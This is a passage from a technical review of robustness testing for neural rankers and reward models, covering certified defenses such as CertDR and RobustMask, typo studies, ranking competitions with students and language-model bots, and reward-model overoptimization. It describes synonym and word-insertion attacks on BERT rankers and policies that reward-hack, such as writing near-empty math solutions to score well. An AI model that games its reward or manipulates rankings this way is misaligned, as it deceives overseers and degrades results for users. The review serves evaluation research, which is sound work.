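2. Make 1,000 random versions of a document by drawing every word from its list, and average the ranker's scores, which run from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate how much the lists for an original word and its replacement overlap in the worst case.
4. Use the overlaps to bound how far an attacker could raise the average score.
5. Certify the query if the gap between the documents at ranks K and K + 1 is larger than that bound.

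The overlap plays the same role as the overlap between noise clouds. If an attacker changes three words and each replacement's list shares 90% of its entries with the original's, the random versions of the original and altered documents overlap by 0.9³ ≈ 73%. The average score can then rise by at most 0.27. With 20 changed words, the bound is 0.88, so certifying the ranking would require a very large score gap between two neighboring documents.

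This explains why the certified rates were low. With a ranker built on BERT and 200 queries per collection, CertDR certified the following shares:

| Certified set | Web documents | Short passages |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| Top 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Top 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| Top 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The rate can rise as K grows because each certificate depends on the gap between the scores at ranks K and K+1. If the fourth and fifth documents have almost equal scores and the sixth scores much lower, the top five may be certifiable when the top four isn't.

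Smoothing also made the ranker less accurate. On web documents, its mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results fell from 0.443 to 0.364, or to 0.226 if it wasn't first trained on randomly altered documents. Smoothing a classifier also usually requires training on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that this training is resource-intensive and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

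The synonym attack PRADA raised the rank of 40.0% of the attacked web documents on certified lists, compared with 96.7% against the undefended ranker. This is consistent with the guarantee, because a document can rise from 60th to 40th without entering the top ten. Only 3.0% of the 200 queries were certifiable at K = 10, so the 40.0% comes from six queries.

### Masking words

CertDR's guarantee requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. *RobustMask*, from December 2025, drops this assumption and lets the attacker replace a limited number of words with anything at all. It hides a random selection of words, scores the masked document, and averages the scores over 50 to 200 masked copies. A copy in which every altered word is hidden gets the same score as before the attack. With T words in the document, k of them visible and R altered, the share of copies that show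 at least one altered word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a 50-word passage with 5 words visible, Δ is 0.10 if the attacker alters one word and 0.42 if they alter five. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most Δ.

*RobustMask* reports certifying 58% of queries at K = 10, and over 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their words. It compares the 58% with 9.5% for CertDR, but the two figures are for different kinds of attack. CertDR's attacker can change every word, but only to a listed synonym, while RobustMask's attacker can change only some of the words, but to any other words.

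The rates also depend on a formula that appears to be wrong as published. To get a tighter bound, the paper multiplies Δ by two further numbers, one of which is 1/C(T, k), the probability of any single choice of visible words. Suppose a document has two words, with one visible at a time, and the attacker changes one word so that its score goes from 0 to 1, while the other word scores 0. The average rises by 0.5, but the published bound on the rise is at most 0.25. For a 50-word passage with 20 visible words, the extra factor is about one in 47 trillion, so the bound would be practically zero and almost every query would pass. The reported rates are much lower, so the experiments may have used a different calculation.

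The second number is the average score of the attacked text. The method estimates it from random samples instead of the worst words an attacker could choose. Setting both numbers to 1 gives a valid but much weaker bound. With 5 of 50 words visible, protecting against changes to 30% of the words would then require a score gap of 0.85 between the documents at ranks 10 and 11. The certified rates are best treated as unproven until someone corrects the proof and repeats the calculation.

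Masking may still be a good practical defense. With 60% of words hidden, the ranker's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO fell only from 0.343 to 0.341, compared with 0.319 for CertDR. With 90% hidden, the PRADA attack's success rate on another set of queries fell from 78.6% to 23.8%, though this doesn't guarantee that the ranker would resist other attacks.

### The price and scope of a guarantee

The certificate covers only the smoothed model, so a developer has to deploy that model to benefit from it, and each prediction then requires many runs of the original model. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies of each photograph in the age test and describe their approximation as highly accurate from about 10,000 copies. If a large forecasting model takes one minute per run, 10,000 runs would take about a week on one machine.

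The guarantee also holds only with a probability the tester chooses. If each certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, up to 50 in 1,000 will be wrong on average. The tester can choose a higher probability, but that takes more samples or gives a smaller radius.

The same radius covers a smaller change per value as inputs get larger. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.0013 per value, about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Zhang and Frank cite proofs that the radius a smoothed model can certify has to shrink as the number of input values grows if the model is to stay accurate. Measuring the gradient improves the bound but doesn't remove this limit.

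Finally, a certificate covers only the kinds of change it is defined for. A guarantee about small numerical noise doesn't apply to fog on a road. RobustMask compares texts position by position, so inserting one word at the front of a document shifts every later word and can count as changing nearly all of them. Its proof therefore guarantees almost no protection against inserted text, which was among the most effective attacks on rankers. In tests, masking 90% of the words reduced the success rate of attacks that insert query words from 92.9% to 11.9%, but the proof doesn't guarantee that reduction.

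## What a robustness figure predicts about real use

An attack success rate or a certified radius describes how a model behaves under changes that a tester chose. In real use, the changes come from users who mistype queries, publishers who rewrite pages to rank higher, and training that pushes a language model toward whatever its reward model scores well. A developer who picks the model with the best robustness figure assumes that it will also perform best under these changes.

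### Typing errors, reworded queries and sensor noise

Ordinary variation in how people word their queries can make a ranker's results worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021) generated alternative queries for the same information need and found that ranking quality fell by 20% on average. Its four categories of variation cover 57% of the differences in UQV100, a collection of queries that people wrote for the same needs, so the test left out much of the real variation. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes misspellings as especially harmful, but notes that variation doesn't always make results worse.

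*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* added random typos to MS MARCO queries and tested 11 rankers. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank over the first 100 results. BM25 and QL are older formulas based on word counts. Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART learn from hand-chosen features, and the rest are neural networks.

| Ranker | No typo | One typo | Two typos | Drop after one typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
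| DSSM | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.8% |
| Duet | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 5.5% |
| Conv-KNRM | 0.172 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 11.1% |
| LambdaMART | 0.271 | 0.235 | 0.210 | 13.2% |
| Prank | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.122 | 20.4% |
| RankSVM | 0.254 | 0.201 | 0.136 | 20.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.336 | 0.261 | 0.164 | 22.5% |
| BM25 | 0.261 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 23.3% |
| BERT | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.138 | 27.6% |
| QL | 0.222 | 0.154 | 0.121 | 30.7% |
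| DRMM | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.083 | 34.5% |

(The study gives ColBERT's drop as 26.1%, which doesn't match its own scores.)

DSSM has the smallest drop and the worst results on clean queries. It breaks words into short strings of letters, which helps with typos. But its score also fell by only 1% when the researchers added, removed or replaced a whole word at random, which often changes the query's meaning. A ranker that barely used the query would look just as stable. Users care about the quality that remains, which is highest for ColBERT with no typo or one, and for LambdaMART with two.

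Raval and Verma's one-word attack, which edited relevant passages, gives almost the opposite order for similar rankers. On MS MARCO, it hurt Duet and KNRM (the predecessor of Conv-KNRM) far more than DRMM. This is only a hint, not a measured correlation, because the two studies trained their models separately, the other study changed queries instead of passages, and the attack hurt DRMM the most on WikiQA.

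### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

For a linear ranker with weights w, a change v to a document's features moves its score by at most the length of w times the length of v, as Goren and colleagues show with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖v‖

The two sides are equal only when v points along w or directly against it, and an attacker looks for those directions. The effects of a random change mostly cancel, as in the coin-toss example. With the 26 features in the experiments, a random change typically moves the score by about a fifth of the worst case.

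Ordinary changes are more common in some directions than in others. Suppose two rankers use two features, exact word matches and similarity of meaning, with weights of (4, 3) and (1, 6), and produce similar score gaps between documents. The worst change of length 1 moves the first ranker's score by 5 and the second's by 6.1, so the first looks more robust. But a typo mostly destroys exact matches. A change of length 1 in that feature alone moves the scores by 4 and 1, so typos affect the second ranker much less.

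If a worst-case test shows that no change within the budget causes a failure, then ordinary changes within the budget won't either. But many ordinary changes fall outside the budget. For example, a reworded query may share no words with the original. A failure in the test shows that harmful changes exist, but users may not run into them.

Random noise never caused a failure in the brain-signal tests, but that noise was independent from one value to the next, and real sensor errors may not be. If a model averages readings from 100 thermometers, independent errors of 0.1 degrees shift the result by about 0.01 degrees. A calibration fault that makes every thermometer read 0.1 degrees too high shifts it by 0.1 degrees, which is the most an attacker could achieve by changing each reading by up to 0.1 degrees. Testers should therefore replay recorded sensor errors where they have them.

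Training against one kind of change also may not protect against the other. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) found no consensus on this in earlier work with image classifiers. In its own 320 experiments, training on elastic distortions, wave patterns or partly covered images gave better general protection than adversarial training. For retrievers, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that robustness to attack followed a precise trend with scale after adversarial training, but a noisy one without it. Without that training, a developer can't safely predict a larger retriever's robustness from a smaller one's.

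The closest test of how a ranker handles ordinary variation is to give it real queries, each worded by several people, and score the quality of the results. To find out whether an attack could replace that test, researchers would have to run both on the same large group of trained rankers.

### Authors competing for rank

Publishers search for changes that help them rank higher, though not with gradients. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied this with an eight-round competition among 52 students. Five or six students competed for each of 31 queries, writing texts of up to 150 words. After each round, they saw the ranking and everyone's texts, and could rewrite their own. High ranks earned bonus points toward their course grade. The students didn't know how the ranker worked. The ranker used LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees,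 with added penalties for spam and copying.

Goren and colleagues used these texts to test a prediction from their bound. Developers usually train linear rankers with regularization, a penalty on long weight vectors. A heavier penalty makes w shorter, which further limits how far a given edit can move the score. They concluded that regularization makes rankings more stable, and conjectured that any type of ranker is more robust when it has lower variance, meaning it depends less on the particular training data.

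A shorter w isn't enough by itself, because rescaling all the weights changes no ranking. RankSVM, the linear ranker in the experiments, partly avoids this problem because it is trained to score a more relevant document at least 1 higher than a less relevant one. Where it achieves that gap, a change to one document must have length at least 1/‖w‖ to reverse the pair. But a heavy penalty makes the gap harder to achieve, so the prediction needed an experimental test.

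Goren and colleagues trained RankSVM with 189 penalty settings and LambdaMART with 30 combinations of tree size and number of trees. Each version ranked the students' texts from one round and then the same students' texts from the next, and the researchers measured how much the order changed. For RankSVM, the rank correlation between the length of the weight vector and the share of pairs that swapped order was 0.33, and it was higher among the 71 versions with vectors shorter than 15. For LambdaMART, the correlation between model size and the share of swapped pairs was 0.73.

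They also compared one tuned version of each ranker. Under LambdaMART, 34% of pairs changed order between rounds and the top text changed 60% of the time, compared with 26% and 40% under RankSVM. RankSVM's rankings were also slightly more accurate, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

A developer can calculate the length of w before anyone edits a document, and the students had a real reason to look for edits that worked. The RankSVM result is therefore direct evidence that a robustness figure can predict behavior under manipulation, at least among versions of one model. It is weaker evidence for comparisons between different kinds of ranker, because RankSVM ranked texts that the students had written for a LambdaMART ranker. RankSVM's advantage might shrink if authors could see its rankings and respond to them.

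The number of swaps is also an imperfect measure of harm. Some swaps are appropriate, since a student who improves a text should rise in the ranking. Goren and colleagues left the effect on relevance for later work. If all the students adopt the same trick, the order may stay the same while every text gets worse. The share of relevant texts fell during the competition, although 87% were relevant overall.

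*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* tested its 11 types of ranker on the same texts. BM25 and QL had the fewest changes at the top of their rankings, and LambdaMART had the most. This order is roughly the reverse of the one for typos (rank correlation about −0.66). The rankers had different training data in the two tests, so this compares designs rather than identical models. Still, a single robustness ranking wouldn't work for both uses.

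BM25's first place also shows the limits of reusing old texts. Its score rises when a document repeats the query's words, so authors who knew BM25 would rank their documents could repeat those words. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) point out that more query words should not necessarily mean a higher score once authors have a reason to add them. They also argue that competition undermines the probability ranking principle, the standard rule of ordering documents by how likely they are to be relevant.

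### Competitions with language models

Later work has automated the edits that authors make to raise a document's rank. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that replaces one passage of a document to raise its rank while keeping its quality, using only observed rankings. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to authors who want one document to rank well for several queries, and shows that information from several queries helps to predict which document will rank first next.

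In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), bots built on language models competed against students. The best bots compared well with the students and an earlier automated method. *RLRF* (October 2025) adds training. Language models compete in a simulation, the ranker's rankings are turned into preference data, and an agent is trained on the data to learn which rewrites work. Its agents all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a publisher using a current frontier model would probably be a stronger opponent.

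In these competitions, every author reacts to the others, which most attacks leave out. According to *CSP* (2025), which presents a competition simulator, a key strategy in the earliest student competitions was to imitate the documents that had ranked highest in previous rounds. EMPRA automates a similar idea by moving a sentence toward the top-ranked passage, but it changes one passage while the rest of the list stays fixed.

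Simulated authors also make it practical to repeat a competition with many rankers. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes one such setup, with two rankers of each of three types (word-matching, embedding-based and language-model) and agents that write both documents and queries. A researcher could measure each ranker's attack success rate beforehand and check whether it predicts how many poor documents reach the top after several rounds. Until someone does, the link between the two is an inference. The attack on a live shopping platform described earlier shows that manipulation can work in practice, but not that a ranker with a better robustness figure would have prevented it.

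For a particular search engine, the test closest to real use is a competition of several rounds against the ranker it will use, after which people judge the top results.

### Training a language model against the scores

To show that a reward model's robustness figure predicts how much a policy will exploit it during training, researchers would need to measure the figure for many reward models, train a policy against each in the same way, and compare the figures with the policies' true quality. They would also have to account for each reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers, since higher accuracy alone can improve a policy.

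True quality is difficult to measure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes judging a reward model through the policy it produces as expensive, noisy and dependent on many training choices. Human approval is also both the training signal and the test, so the two can fail together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model as the true score, while the policy learned from an imperfect "proxy" model.

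Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this approach to test accuracy as a predictor. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed, then let each take a turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured success as

(gain in gold score when training on the proxy) / (gain in gold score when training on the gold model)

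If training on the gold model raises the gold score by 2 and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A negative ratio means training on the proxy made the policy worse.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. These correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice, because the ten models shared a starting network and differed mainly in label errors. A shared starting network may also give the gold model some of the same errors as the proxy, which would hide part of the exploitation.

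Accuracy seems to predict less among strong reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists results for eight strong reward models closely matched to the policy. Their benchmark scores have a rank correlation of about 0.45 with best-of-n results and −0.28 with PPO results. The model with the lowest benchmark score, 55.5, gave the best PPO policy, but the PPO results span only 1.2 points, so chance could explain the order. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) likewise found that a reward model's loss on held-out data didn't predict whether training would exploit the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It found little or no relation between accuracy and policy quality among models of the same size.

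All of these studies test accuracy or loss, not resistance to attack. A test of weaknesses may predict later performance better. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models indicate later performance better than averages do. This makes sense if training favors exploiting whichever weakness raises the reward most. *HARVE* (2026) shows that an average can hide a large weakness. Eight reward models preferred a good answer to one that exploited a scoring weakness in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21% of pairs in the category called "hedge stripping".

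An attack can also miss the weakness that training finds. Tiwari and colleagues searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to mathematics problems:

| Process reward model | Average score before | Average score with added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) |

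By this test, the Qwen model is the most robust, but policies trained on its scores learned to avoid errors by writing very short solutions with almost no content. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and raising one step's score can lower another's. The attack could only add tokens, so it couldn't leave out steps as a policy can. It also lowered the score it was meant to raise, which is as much a sign of a poor search as of a robust model.

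Conversely, an attack can expose weaknesses that training doesn't, as the gibberish attack probably did. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude from earlier work that reward hacking mostly exploits features of meaningful text.

Experiments that change robustness directly are more encouraging. Policies trained on Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models were slightly better, and those trained on Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward model kept improving for longer. But these experiments compare a few models before and after hardening, so they can't show whether an attack success rate would correctly rank reward models from different developers.

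That would take more reward models than most of these studies used. With ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 40 models, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.77.

For a single reward model, the test closest to real use is a training run with the intended policy and settings, in which people judge answers at several points. Best-of-n takes less compute, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But the best-of-n and PPO rankings of the eight strong models in *RewardBench 2* are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore treat best-of-n as an early check and still test the reward model in training.
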